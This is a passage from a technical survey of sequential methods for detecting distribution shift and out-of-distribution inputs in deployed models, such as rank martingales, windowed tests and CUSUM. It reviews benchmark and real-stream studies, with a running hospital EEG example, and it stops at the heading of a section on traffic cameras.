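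On ImageNet-C with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delays were 51 and 245. The restarting method detected 82% of these shifts within 100 images, and neither older martingale detected any that quickly. The older methods did better only when the corruption began after 125 clean images. A warm-up period without bets kept their wealth from shrinking for much of that time.

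All three methods kept their false-alarm rates below 5%, except that the standard martingale reached 10% on ImageNet-C with 4,000 reference images. Each reference size had only ten random seeds, so a single unlucky sequence of clean images might explain the 10% rate.

Even with Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm, the total computation for the restarting method grows slightly faster than the square of the number of samples. A monitor that runs for months would have to simplify the calculation or restart from time to time, and each restart would add a new 5% allowance for false alarms.

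### An exact rule for the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference set fixed but need no charge for its errors. A set of $n$ reference scores divides the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and each new score falls into one of them. Without a shift, the probability that score $t$ falls into gap $j$, given where the earlier ones fell, is exactly

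$$\frac{1+N_{t-1,j}}{n+t},$$

where $N_{t-1,j}$ is the number of earlier stream scores in that gap. With four reference scores there are five gaps, and the first new score has a probability of 1/5 for each. If it lands in the top gap, the probability for that gap rises to 2/6, because the gap is now more likely to be a wide one.

The gambler bets on the difference between the actual rank and the average rank that this rule predicts. This bet is exactly fair for any distribution of scores. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, averaged over all possible reference sets. The limit from Shaer and colleagues instead applies to each individual reference set that is good enough.

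Kuang and Xia repeated the earlier simulations of shifts in the average and ran each setting 1,000 times. In all nine settings, their method needed 10% to 23% fewer samples than the conditional martingale to reach an 80% chance of detection. The advantage was much larger with small reference sets. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images, the number of samples needed for an 80% chance of detection was:

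| Reference images | Kuang and Xia's rank bet | Standard martingale | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The failure with 20 images is consistent with the correction for reference error. At $\delta=0.1$ the correction would be 0.27, so only a score with an AUROC above 0.77 would have a positive signal.

The same framework can detect a change in spread. Kuang and Xia replace the rank $u$ with its distance from the middle, $|2u-1|-\tfrac12$, which is high for scores in either tail. They simulated three shifts that leave the average rank at 0.5, including one that makes the standard deviation 1.5 times larger. Within 1,000 samples, all the martingales based on plain ranks had detection rates near zero, while the one based on distance from the middle had a rate near one. Splitting the initial wealth equally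 between bets on rank and bets on distance detects both kinds of shift with only slightly more delay.

This method has its own form of contamination, because the rule for the next rank learns from the stream. If the shift is present from the start, the expected payoff of a given bet shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$. With 50 reference scores, it halves after 52 samples, so a shift that goes undetected at first may stay undetected. For a shift after $\nu$ ID samples, Kuang and Xia's bound on the delay includes a term that grows with the square root of $\nu$, while the term in Liu and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of $\nu$. Neither pair of methods has been compared in an experiment.

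Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed reference set limits every test that controls false alarms, in their averaged sense, for all possible distributions. An endless stream reveals everything about the new distribution but nothing more about the old one. For a normal distribution whose average moves by $\mu$ standard deviations, the chance of ever detecting the shift at the 5% level is at most

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-1.645\right).$$

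For the audio score, with a shift of 0.91 standard deviations, the upper limit on this chance is 89% with ten reference scores and more than 99% with 25. For a score with an AUROC of 0.6, the limit is 56% with 25 reference scores and 97% with 100. A hospital with thousands of adult clips can ignore this limit if it uses enough of them as its reference.

### Correlated scores and the return to normal

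All these martingales assume that ID scores are independent or at least exchangeable, and EEG clips are neither. In one of Shaer and colleagues' own experiments, each value in the stream was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The stream's average was zero, the same as the reference average, so its average rank was 0.5. The conditional martingale still raised an alarm, sooner than the two methods it was compared with. Correlated scores stay high or low for a while, and a gambler who adapts the stake can profit from each run.

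In that experiment the alarm counted as a success because the stream did differ from the independent reference scores. In the hospital it would be a false alarm caused by ordinary adult recordings. One remedy is to bet only on every fifth clip. If the correlation again starts at 0.5 and halves with each further clip, clips five apart have a correlation of 0.03. But the test then uses only a fifth of the data, so a delay of 15 samples becomes about 75. A threshold calibrated on unbroken adult recordings avoids this loss.

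These methods also stop at the first alarm, and Liu and colleagues note that their theory does not directly cover recurring changes. To label the whole stream, the hospital needs a rule for clearing the flag. It could reset the wealth to 1 after each alarm. The alarm would then recur every few dozen clips while the children's clips last, and a much longer gap between alarms would suggest that the adults had returned. Waiting for that gap adds a second delay, and with these resets the lifetime guarantee no longer covers the monitor as a whole.

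The hospital could also reverse the test, using confirmed children's clips as the reference and waiting for an alarm when the stream stops resembling them. It would first need to collect enough of those clips, and an alarm would show only that the stream had changed again, possibly to a third kind of patient. A windowed test against adult scores has weaker guarantees, but it checks directly for a return to normal.

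Another limitation is that a martingale reacts to harmless shifts as well as harmful ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting the data so that the martingale adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for changes it can't adapt to.

### Controlling false discoveries input by input

The methods so far pool scores to decide whether the stream has changed. A different approach is to test each input separately and limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flagged inputs that are really ID. An algorithm called LOND does this for data that arrive one at a time. It tests input $t$ at the level

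$$\alpha_t=\beta_t\,(D_{t-1}+1),$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is the number of inputs flagged so far and the constants $\beta_t$ add up to the target rate, such as 5%. The constants must shrink over time, but each flag makes the next tests more lenient. A generalised version for OOD detection, g-LOND, which researchers presented at the ICML conference in 2025, controls the rate however the p-values depend on each other. This matters because all the p-values may share one reference set.

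False-discovery control suits OOD inputs that are scattered among normal ones, where windows dilute the signal. It also gives a result for each clip and needs no rule for clearing a flag. However, it does not combine evidence from neighbouring clips. At a level of 0.1%, the audio score catches only about 1.4% of OOD inputs, or 4 of the 300 children's clips. With 50 reference scores it would catch none, because the smallest possible conformal p-value would be 1/51, or about 2%.

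## Evidence from streams assembled from benchmark datasets

Real streams rarely come with a record of when the inputs changed, so researchers build their own by alternating blocks of samples from a test set of familiar inputs and a test set of unfamiliar ones. Because they know the label of every sample and the position of every change point, they can easily count wrong verdicts and measure delays. To imitate the hospital's stream, a researcher could join a random block of adult clips, a random block of children's clips, and another random block of adult clips.

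The researcher also decides how long the blocks last, how many of them are OOD, and whether neighbouring samples resemble each other. These choices can affect the error rate as much as the monitor does.

### TRUST-LAPSE's simulated streams

Bhaskhar and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2022. For each of three kinds of data (images, audio and EEGs), they built 1,000 streams of 10,000 samples. They assembled each stream in blocks, choosing ID or OOD at random for each block, with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, and drawing 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 samples from the chosen distribution. They ran the windowed rank test and the two-group split on each stream, with windows of 25 for images and 50 for audio and EEGs, and counted the samples wrongly judged ID or OOD.

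More than 73% of the EEG streams had an error below 10%, and more than 93% had an error below 20%. For the audio streams, the figures were 85% and 97%. Accuracy was close to 99% in more than 95% of the image streams.

These results are good given how much the scores overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, a halfway threshold on single EEG clips would be wrong about 30% of the time. A monitor that never flagged anything would also do worse. If the three probabilities and six lengths were equally common, its error would stay below 20% in fewer than a fifth of the streams.

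The image results are the least surprising. The published examples use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of small photographs. The score's AUROC was 0.97 when the OOD images were variants of MNIST and 0.87 when they were new classes of photograph. Both are higher than the 0.81 in the earlier tables.

The EEG streams' worse results compared with the audio streams are harder to explain. The EEG score has the higher AUROC, so the error model from the section on window size predicts less noise for EEGs, about 1% compared with 2% for audio. One possible reason is that the unfamiliar EEGs came from two places, a children's hospital and Temple University Hospital. When Bhaskhar and colleagues plotted the scores, the children's clips were closer to the adult clips than the Temple clips were. The children's hospital has similar equipment to the adult hospital and shares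 its location, whereas Temple differs in both equipment and patients. A regime of children's clips would then be harder to detect than the combined AUROC of 0.77 suggests, which is a problem for the hospital in the running example.

### What the scoring rule hides

Bhaskhar and colleagues exempt detections within one window of a change point. When the window and the regime are both 50 samples long, this exemption covers the whole regime, provided that the monitor reacts before the regime ends.

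Two successive blocks can also come from the same distribution, so many joins between blocks are not real change points. The table gives the estimated effect of both features for windows of 50, assuming that all blocks in a stream have the same length and that the three probabilities are equally common.

| Block length | Real change points per stream | Samples within one window after a change point | Streams with no change point |
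|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82 | 41% | 0% |
| 100 | 41 | 20% | 0% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 0% |
| 500 | 8 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 59% |

About half of the samples in the third column would get the wrong label if the boundary were midway between the group averages. The exemption could therefore hide wrong labels on about 20% of the samples when blocks have 50 samples, about 10% when they have 100, and at most 2% when they have 500 or more. The published results combine all the block lengths, so they can't show whether the monitor works on short regimes.

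The bottom row shows a different problem. A stream with two blocks of 5,000 has a 59% chance of containing only one distribution, in which case the two-group split would get about half of the verdicts wrong. If the six lengths were equally common, about 11% of all streams would contain only one distribution. Drawing a new length for every block would hardly help, because about 10% of streams would still have no change point.

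The reported results are inconsistent with so many failures, since fewer than 3% of the audio streams had an error of 20% or more. Bhaskhar and colleagues may have excluded streams without a change point, used some lengths more often than others, or set one boundary for several streams together. The code could settle this. *TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2023) describes it as publicly available, but in April 2023 they wrote on the repository's page that they were still cleaning it up for release.

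It is also unclear which number went into the clustering, but the image results suggest it was probably $U$ or $z$. Clustering p-values would wrongly flag more than a third of the ID windows in a stream that is half OOD, so accuracy could not approach 99%.

### Window choice and shuffled samples

Bhaskhar and colleagues write that their results were relatively robust for windows of 15 to 30 on images and 40 to 60 on audio and EEGs, but they give no figures. Even if the results barely changed, the scoring rule would be a poor guide to window length, because a longer window also gets a longer exemption. The score therefore leaves out most of the delay a long window causes, while still reflecting its main benefit, less noise.

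The TRUST-LAPSE paper also reports error rates only for its own method. For six other scores, including softmax confidence, it plots example streams but doesn't apply the same rank test. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the accuracy comes from the TRUST-LAPSE score and how much comes from pooling 25 or 50 scores of any kind.

A bigger limitation is that the simulated streams were sampled from a shuffled test set. The paper's case for using windows is that neighbouring inputs are related, as in hours of EEG from a seizure clinic. In the simulated streams, neighbours share a distribution but are otherwise unrelated.

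Shuffling removes the correlation that makes an average of 50 real scores noisier than an average of 50 independent ones. It also mixes patients, so a window of 50 adult clips contains many adults, and one with unusual EEGs hardly affects it. In the Stanford data, one adult recording of average length would fill 27 consecutive windows of one-minute clips. If that patient's scores were high, a real monitor might raise the flag for most of a day, but this problem would never appear in the simulated streams.

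### Larger windows and mixed windows

Dadalto and colleagues varied the window size more widely, from 1 to 1,000 images. They drew each window separately at random, so no window slides across a change point. Windows of eight images were enough for their combined score to separate fully OOD photographs from familiar ones perfectly. This score converts 14 scores into percentiles and adds their logarithms.

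The results also include windows of only three images, which show how much a little pooling helps. In the table below, the OOD images are photographs of new kinds of object, and the last column gives the AUROC for telling OOD windows from ID windows.

| Score | AUROC, single images | AUROC, windows of three |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of 14 scores | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| Energy score | 0.887 | 0.934 |
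| Softmax confidence | 0.841 | 0.890 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.739 | 0.776 |
| GradNorm (size of the classifier's gradients) | 0.844 | 0.674 |

Pooling helps the first four scores but makes GradNorm much worse. On a second shift, where cartoons, origami and other depictions replace photographs of familiar objects, GradNorm's AUROC on windows was 0.497, which is chance level. Dadalto and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but a score's AUROC is directly linked to its average test value only for the Mann-Whitney test. A good AUROC on single inputs therefore doesn't guarantee good detection with every windowed test.

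Their only experiment on a continuous stream used ImageNet-C, the corrupted photographs from the section on false alarms. The corruption grew from none to its strongest level while a window of 64 images moved forward one image at a time. They compared each score's moving average with the classifier's accuracy over the same window. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the average correlation was 0.96 for both the combined score and softmax confidence, and 0.81 for the Mahalanobis distance.

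These strong correlations are easy to overrate. The corruption only got worse, so accuracy fell throughout, and any score that rose steadily would have correlated strongly with accuracy. The experiment also had no alarm threshold, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

### A small rise in unknown images

Another design keeps both in-distribution and OOD inputs in the stream throughout and increases the proportion that are OOD. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, had in mind a website where users upload images, and where there are always some images from classes the classifier has never seen. The site's owners need to know when such images become more common.

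Their streams contain 4,000 images each. The proportion of images from unknown classes is 1% in the first half and rises to between 2% and 25% in the second. They tested each of the 24 levels in that range on 10,000 streams, mostly in batches of 100 images. The known images came from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 2012. For the unknown ones, they used 166 classes from the 2010 edition, after finding that many classes with different names in the two editions overlapped.

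The simplest monitor tracks the average softmax confidence of each batch. A second monitor fits a bell curve to the confidences and measures its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the curve for the training data. If the batch has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the training data have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the divergence is

$$D=\log\frac{s}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2}{2s^2}-\frac12.$$

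If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 50%, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.22, so this monitor can detect a change in spread that the average would not show. Jafarzadeh and colleagues truncated the curve because confidence can't exceed 1.

A third monitor ignores ordinary images altogether. It uses the Extreme Value Machine, a classifier that estimates the probability that an image belongs to each known class. If $u(x)$ is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities, the monitor computes

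$$\varepsilon=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0,u(x_i)-\Delta\}-\rho(1-\Delta)\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the batch size, $\Delta$ is a cut-off and $\rho$ is the normal proportion of unknown images. With $N=100$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.01$, one image with $u=0.9$ contributes 0.004 to the average, which is below the allowance of 0.005, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. Three such images contribute 0.012, and $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.007. Images below the cut-off contribute nothing, so noise in their $u$ values has no effect.

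This is much better suited than a rank test to detecting a small change in proportion. If a score has an AUROC of 0.85, a rise of one percentage point in the proportion of OOD inputs moves the average rank by only 0.0035. By Noether's formula, a rank test would need about 70,000 images to detect that change with 90% power, even with a very long reference window, but the second half of each stream has only 2,000.

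The divergence monitors and the cut-off monitor performed about equally well with batches of 100, and all clearly beat the average confidence. With batches of 20 or 25, and a limit of 1% on false detections, the Extreme Value Machine's scores worked better than softmax confidence. Larger batches made every method more accurate but slower to respond, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues considered 100 a good compromise.

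With the threshold set high enough to avoid all false detections, the best method still missed the change in 5.68% of tests. That figure probably doesn't describe the smallest increases, because even a perfect image classifier would often miss a rise to 2% in the proportion of unknown images. A monitor with such a classifier could raise an alarm whenever a batch of 100 contained five or more unknown images. If the unknown images arrived at random, the monitor would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm during the first half of the stream. After a rise to 2%, it would detect the change in only about 65% of streams. The remaining misses come from random variation in the proportion of unknown images, so a better score could not remove them.

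### An unseen digit that stays or disappears

In an experiment with MNIST, Ackerman and colleagues varied how a shift arrives and whether it lasts. They trained a simple classifier on nine of the ten digits and used the missing digit as the OOD class. Each stream had 100 batches of 20 images, and the missing digit appeared only after batch 50. The score was the classifier's confidence in its prediction. As with the EEGs, confidence was sometimes higher on the missing digit than on the familiar ones.

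In some streams, the new digit immediately made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the images. In others, its share increased gradually, and in a third group it appeared suddenly and vanished after 15 batches, or 300 images. Each scenario had 400 streams, 50 for each of eight missing digits.

The change-point model from the previous section was compared with two uncorrected tests. One uses a t-test at the 5% level to compare each new batch with the first batch. It makes 49 comparisons before the change, and roughly 60% of streams would be expected to have at least one false alarm in that time. The figure would be 92% if the comparisons were independent, but they all share the first batch. The other test tries every possible split of the history into two parts, and it gave a false alarm before the change in almost every stream.

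The change-point model had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5% when it compared whole distributions, and about 10% when it used a t-test. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm over the whole stretch of 1,000 in-distribution images, which is about one in 20,000 per image.

The model rarely missed a change. Delays were shortest when unfamiliar digits completely replaced the familiar ones, and longest when the change was gradual. The model was also slow to detect a sudden rise to only 25% unfamiliar digits, and missed it more often than most other changes. This agrees with the calculation for mixed windows, in which a signal a quarter as strong requires 16 times as many scores.

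Of these streams, the ones in which the new digit disappears are most like the hospital's. But the experiment counted a single alarm after the change as success and did not require the monitor to recognise the return to normal. A regime of 300 images is also long compared with the amount of data needed to detect a complete change.

Ackerman and colleagues ranked the methods with a single loss, which adds 1,000 points for a false alarm and 250 for a missed change. A delay adds between 0 and 250 points, and adds more when more of the images are OOD. This four-to-one ratio suits a company that would retrain its model after every alarm. A hospital that responded to an alarm only by asking a specialist to check some clips might prefer the opposite ratio, which could change the ranking.

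### Detection rates without false alarms

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared two open-source monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested the libraries on photographs from other collections. They kept only the classes that the collections had in common, so the shift came from differences in places, cameras and image processing. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on the UCMerced collection.

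Each test ran on the shifted photographs in separate windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and its detection rate was the share of windows it flagged. Larger windows generally raised the detection rate, but the tests differed widely. Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a consistently high rate even with 16 images. NannyML's test based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, had a low rate on small windows and improved as the windows grew.

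These tests used the classifier's internal features directly. Methods that give each photograph its own OOD score had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, similar to those of the TRUST-LAPSE scores on audio and EEGs. By Noether's formula, a rank test on such scores would need 12 to 20 test scores for 90% power with a very long reference window. Reliable detection with 16 photographs is therefore plausible.

The detection rates are hard to interpret because Almansour and Tonguz counted only shifted windows, which means a test that flagged every window would score 100%. They don't give a false-alarm rate on familiar photographs, so the highest detection rate may only reflect a more lenient threshold.

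Their delay figures also leave out the time needed to fill a window, and include only the computing time once it is full, because the arrival rate depends on the application. A drone that takes one photograph a second fills a window of 64 in just over a minute, but the hospital needs more than an hour. The few milliseconds a monitor might save with a faster library make no practical difference compared with these waits.

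### False alarms when nothing changes

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured alarms on data that had not shifted, using about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 features such as age and education. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing one batch a day at random from the reference data, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. In separate runs, Singh gradually increased people's ages by up to 20 years over ten days.

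The experiment compared five detectors. The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts each feature into bins and compares the proportions. If $r_i$ and $q_i$ are the proportions in bin $i$ of the reference and the batch, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-r_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{r_i},$$

and the usual threshold is 0.2. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the batch from the reference and raises an alarm if its AUROC reaches 0.6. The others were the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and two tests that compare all the features together, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD).

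| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Shifted days detected, 20-year change in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 46% |

PSI fails on small batches because its usual threshold ignores batch size. Without any shift, a PSI with ten bins averages roughly $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records, or 0.18 when $n=50$. This average is just below the threshold, so with 14 features, at least one is likely to have a PSI above the threshold every day. At $n=200$, the average is 0.045. A threshold on test values chosen for one window size can fail in the same way when the window size changes.

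A low false-alarm rate doesn't by itself show that a test can detect shifts. MMD almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed every change in age, even one of 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did best overall, with an average delay of two days for the largest change and 7.4 days for a change of five years.

The false-alarm rates of the three statistical tests are suspiciously low. A 5% test that runs once a day should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 separate tests at that level would give many more. The three tests averaged 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms. Singh also ran them with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Singh probably used the stricter level both times. The paper also gives that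 level as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

The experiment is good evidence that PSI needs large batches, at least on this dataset, but poor evidence about Bonferroni corrections. Even the PSI result comes from an easy case, because every batch is a random sample of the reference data and so batches don't differ systematically by day or season. Real data can vary from day to day while still being in-distribution, and a monitor may flag that variation as a shift.

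### Agreement between the studies, and the limits of joined datasets

All three studies that compared window sizes on shifted data found that larger windows or batches detect shifts more reliably, although they used different tests and images. Jafarzadeh et al. and Ackerman et al. also found that shifts are harder to detect when only a small fraction of the inputs are OOD, as the mixed-window formula predicts.

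These studies don't test whether a window can be too long, which is the other half of the theory. Dadalto and colleagues, like Almansour and Tonguz, draw separate windows, so no window straddles a change point and the only disadvantage of a longer window is the longer wait. Bhaskhar and colleagues used both sliding windows and short blocks, but their scoring rule doesn't count most of the errors that a long window would cause. None of the studies gives an error rate for each combination of window size and regime length.

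Such an experiment would take little effort. For the audio score, the error model predicts that doubling the window from 50 to 100 samples would greatly increase the error with regimes of 100 samples but reduce it with regimes of 5,000. Anyone with the scores could test this by counting every wrong label and reporting the error separately for each regime length.

Results on joined datasets also depend on what the experimenter labels OOD. The TRUST-LAPSE audio score had an AUROC of 0.739 when Bhaskhar and colleagues counted spoken digits from a second dataset as familiar, but 0.506 when they counted those digits as OOD along with the other words. The same change raised the AUROC from 0.644 to 0.821 for another score, based on how much the classifier's predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The TRUST-LAPSE score responds mainly to which word someone said, while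 the other score responds strongly to which dataset the recording came from. A stream that joins two datasets with different microphones could therefore make the other score look excellent, even if it would miss a change of vocabulary recorded on the same microphone.

The change from one dataset to the next is also unusually clear-cut. A hospital ward might admit one child, then two, while adults continue to arrive, some with EEGs that resemble a child's. The experiments with gradual change cover part of this, but they draw each image at random from a fixed pool. A false-alarm rate measured on such a pool includes random sampling variation but not the changes in equipment, staff and patients that occur while a real stream is still in-distribution.

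## Evidence from recorded real-world streams

A recorded stream keeps its inputs in the order they arrived. Neighbouring inputs resemble each other, normal conditions vary, and a regime can last minutes or half a day. To get known change points, researchers either mark the changes by hand or add artificial ones to a real recording.

### How much evidence a window really holds

Suppose a window of 50 EEG clips contains ten clips from each of five adults, and each adult's clips all have the same score. The rank test treats the 50 scores as independent, but only five are. With a very long reference window, the standard deviation of $z$ is then $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ instead of 1, and a threshold of 1.96 on $|z|$ flags 54% of windows even though nothing has shifted.

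Real scores are less extreme. A simple model says that the percentiles of neighbouring scores have a correlation of $\rho$, and that scores $k$ samples apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. The average of $w$ such percentiles varies as much as the average of

$$w_{\text{eff}}=\frac{w}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{w-1}\left(1-\frac kw\right)\rho^k}\approx w\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. The standard deviation of $z$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{w/w_{\text{eff}}}$. For windows of 50 and a very long reference window, this gives:

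| Correlation between neighbours | Effective number of scores | ID windows flagged by a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 34 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 62% |

A longer window doesn't reduce these false flags. At a correlation of 0.9, a window of 500 scores carries only as much information as about 27 independent ones. The test treats all 500 as independent, so it still flags 65% of in-distribution windows.

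The hospital could instead raise the threshold, which would have to be 7.7 for windows of 50 clips at a correlation of 0.9. A window of children's clips has an average $z$ of 6.6, so the monitor would miss more than half of the fully shifted windows. It would need windows of about 220 clips, or more than three and a half hours, to reach the 90% power that 12 independent scores would give. Longer windows therefore help with correlated scores, but only if the threshold is corrected.

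### Alarms on unaltered recordings

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how dependence affects a test martingale. They used five public recordings of weather, electricity use, road traffic and electricity transformers, with test periods of 12,922 to 52,117 time steps. Three models forecast each stream 96 steps ahead, and a filter corrected the forecasts as the true values arrived. The monitor's score was the size of the forecast error, scaled by the error the filter expected.

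At the 5% level, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on unaltered recordings. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent simulated scores, so the alarms came from the data rather than the betting rule. The correcting filter was not the only cause, because a standard martingale also raised an alarm in all 45 runs on the errors of the uncorrected models.

Some of the dependence between scores comes from overlapping forecast targets. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are nearly the same. If the underlying noise is independent, scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$. In a simulation that changed only this overlap, the number of runs with a false alarm rose from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

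Test values from overlapping windows are related in the same way, so anyone who combines the rank test with a martingale should bet on the individual scores rather than on the test values.

When Han and colleagues kept only every 96th saved score, the fraction of sequences with an alarm fell from about 65% to 3% or 4%. But a live version that passed only every 96th score to the martingale still raised an alarm in 10 or 11 of 45 unaltered runs, far above 5%. When a lasting change was added, the live version raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs. The median delay was only four or five of the spaced-out scores, but this amounted to 405 or 501 steps of the stream, depending on how soon the true values became available.

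An alarm on an unaltered recording may be correct, since the weather or traffic may really have changed. The simulation provides stronger evidence about false alarms because its noise never changes. The study also shows that a detector can miss a lasting change when it monitors the errors of a model that keeps updating itself. Within 960 steps of such a change, one detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it used the original model's errors, but in none when it used the updating model's errors, because that model had already adapted to the change.

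### Normal driving has easy and hard stretches

An autonomous vehicle predicts where nearby road users will move and observes where they went moments later, so it can use its prediction error as the score. The hospital, by contrast, has to wait for a specialist. A series of three studies runs sequential tests on these prediction errors.

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, took 2,500 test scenes from each of three datasets: ApolloScape (about 50 minutes of annotated city traffic), NGSIM (45 minutes of American highway traffic) and nuScenes (1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore). To create a shift with a known start, they moved one point in a vehicle's observed path by a small, physically plausible amount, chosen to mislead the prediction model. This raised the average distance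 between predicted and actual positions by 35% to 165%, depending on the model and dataset.

CUSUM needs a density for the OOD errors, and Guo and colleagues varied how much of it the monitor knew. The best-informed version had the full ID and OOD distributions, each a mixture of two bell curves. Another replaced the OOD mixture with a single bell curve of the right average and spread, and a third did this for both distributions. For a monitor that knows nothing about the OOD errors, they use the ID density $f$ moved up by a guessed minimum shift $\kappa$, so each error $\epsilon_t$ adds

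$$\log\frac{f(\epsilon_t-\kappa)}{f(\epsilon_t)}.$$

The guessed shift $\kappa$ must not be too large. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true shift is $\eta$, the average gain per OOD sample is $\kappa(\eta-\kappa/2)/\sigma^2$, which is positive only when $\kappa$ is less than twice $\eta$. This is consistent with the paper's example, where the test detects a true shift of 2.5 with a guess of 1 but not with guesses of 5 or 10.

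In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) repeated the comparison with an improved detector. The delays below are in samples:

| What the monitor knows | Delay, Guo and colleagues | Delay, Guo and Su |
|---|---|---|
| Full ID and OOD distributions | 3 | 8.2 |
| Full ID distribution, average and spread of OOD errors | 5 | 9.1 |
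| Average and spread of both | 8 | – |
| ID distribution and a guessed minimum shift | – | 12.4 |

The columns come from different detectors and settings, so only differences within a column are informative. Knowing less about the OOD errors slows detection, but not drastically. In the 2024 study, two simpler methods took 15 and 50 samples to detect the shift at the same mean time to a false alarm. The faster method is a weak baseline because it compares each new error with a moving average of recent errors, which soon includes shifted ones. Neither study tested a windowed rank test against a fixed reference.

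All these delays exclude the wait for the true path. Predictions cover 6 frames in ApolloScape and 25 in NGSIM, so the complete error for the first shifted prediction is available only 6 or 25 frames after that prediction is made.

The 2025 study's main finding is that prediction errors on ID data (normal traffic) fall into a low mode when traffic is simple and a high mode when road users interact closely. The high mode accounts for between 6% and 42% of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. A single threshold therefore tends to be too sensitive in heavy traffic or too slow on an open road.

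The detector estimates the current mode from the latest error, then uses a separate CUSUM total and threshold for each mode. In simulations where the mode tended to persist, this reduced the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 samples and increased the mean time to a false alarm from about 1,200 to 2,200 samples. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 samples. OOD errors may resemble the errors of ordinary heavy traffic, in which case the detector would assign them to the high mode, where they count as much weaker evidence of a shift.

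The reported false-alarm rates are hard to interpret. Guo and Su give rates of 0.034 to 0.036 for the three delays in the table, and define the rate as one divided by the mean time to a false alarm. That would mean a false alarm about every 29 samples, compared with one per 1,200 to 3,000 in their simulations of changing modes, so the figures can't apply to the same setting. The 2024 study similarly gives both 0.20 and 1.01 as the average evidence per OOD sample in what should be the same case.

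The most recent study, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, fits a two-state hidden Markov model to the ID errors. The estimated probability of switching modes at each step is 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway, 0.50 at intersections with traffic lights and 0.91 in crowded pedestrian areas. A mode therefore lasts about seven steps on average on the highway but barely more than one among pedestrians, so a correction for autocorrelation that suits one setting could be wrong for another.

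The detector compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from in-distribution data. A rank test can't distinguish the sequences 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 because they contain the same values, but their consecutive pairs differ. Comparing pairs can therefore reveal a change in how quickly errors switch modes, even if the errors are no larger. The detector reached AUROCs of 0.93 on NGSIM, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on ApolloScape, compared with 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69 for a CUSUM based on single Gaussians.

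### STREAM-OOD: 1,440 hours of traffic cameras

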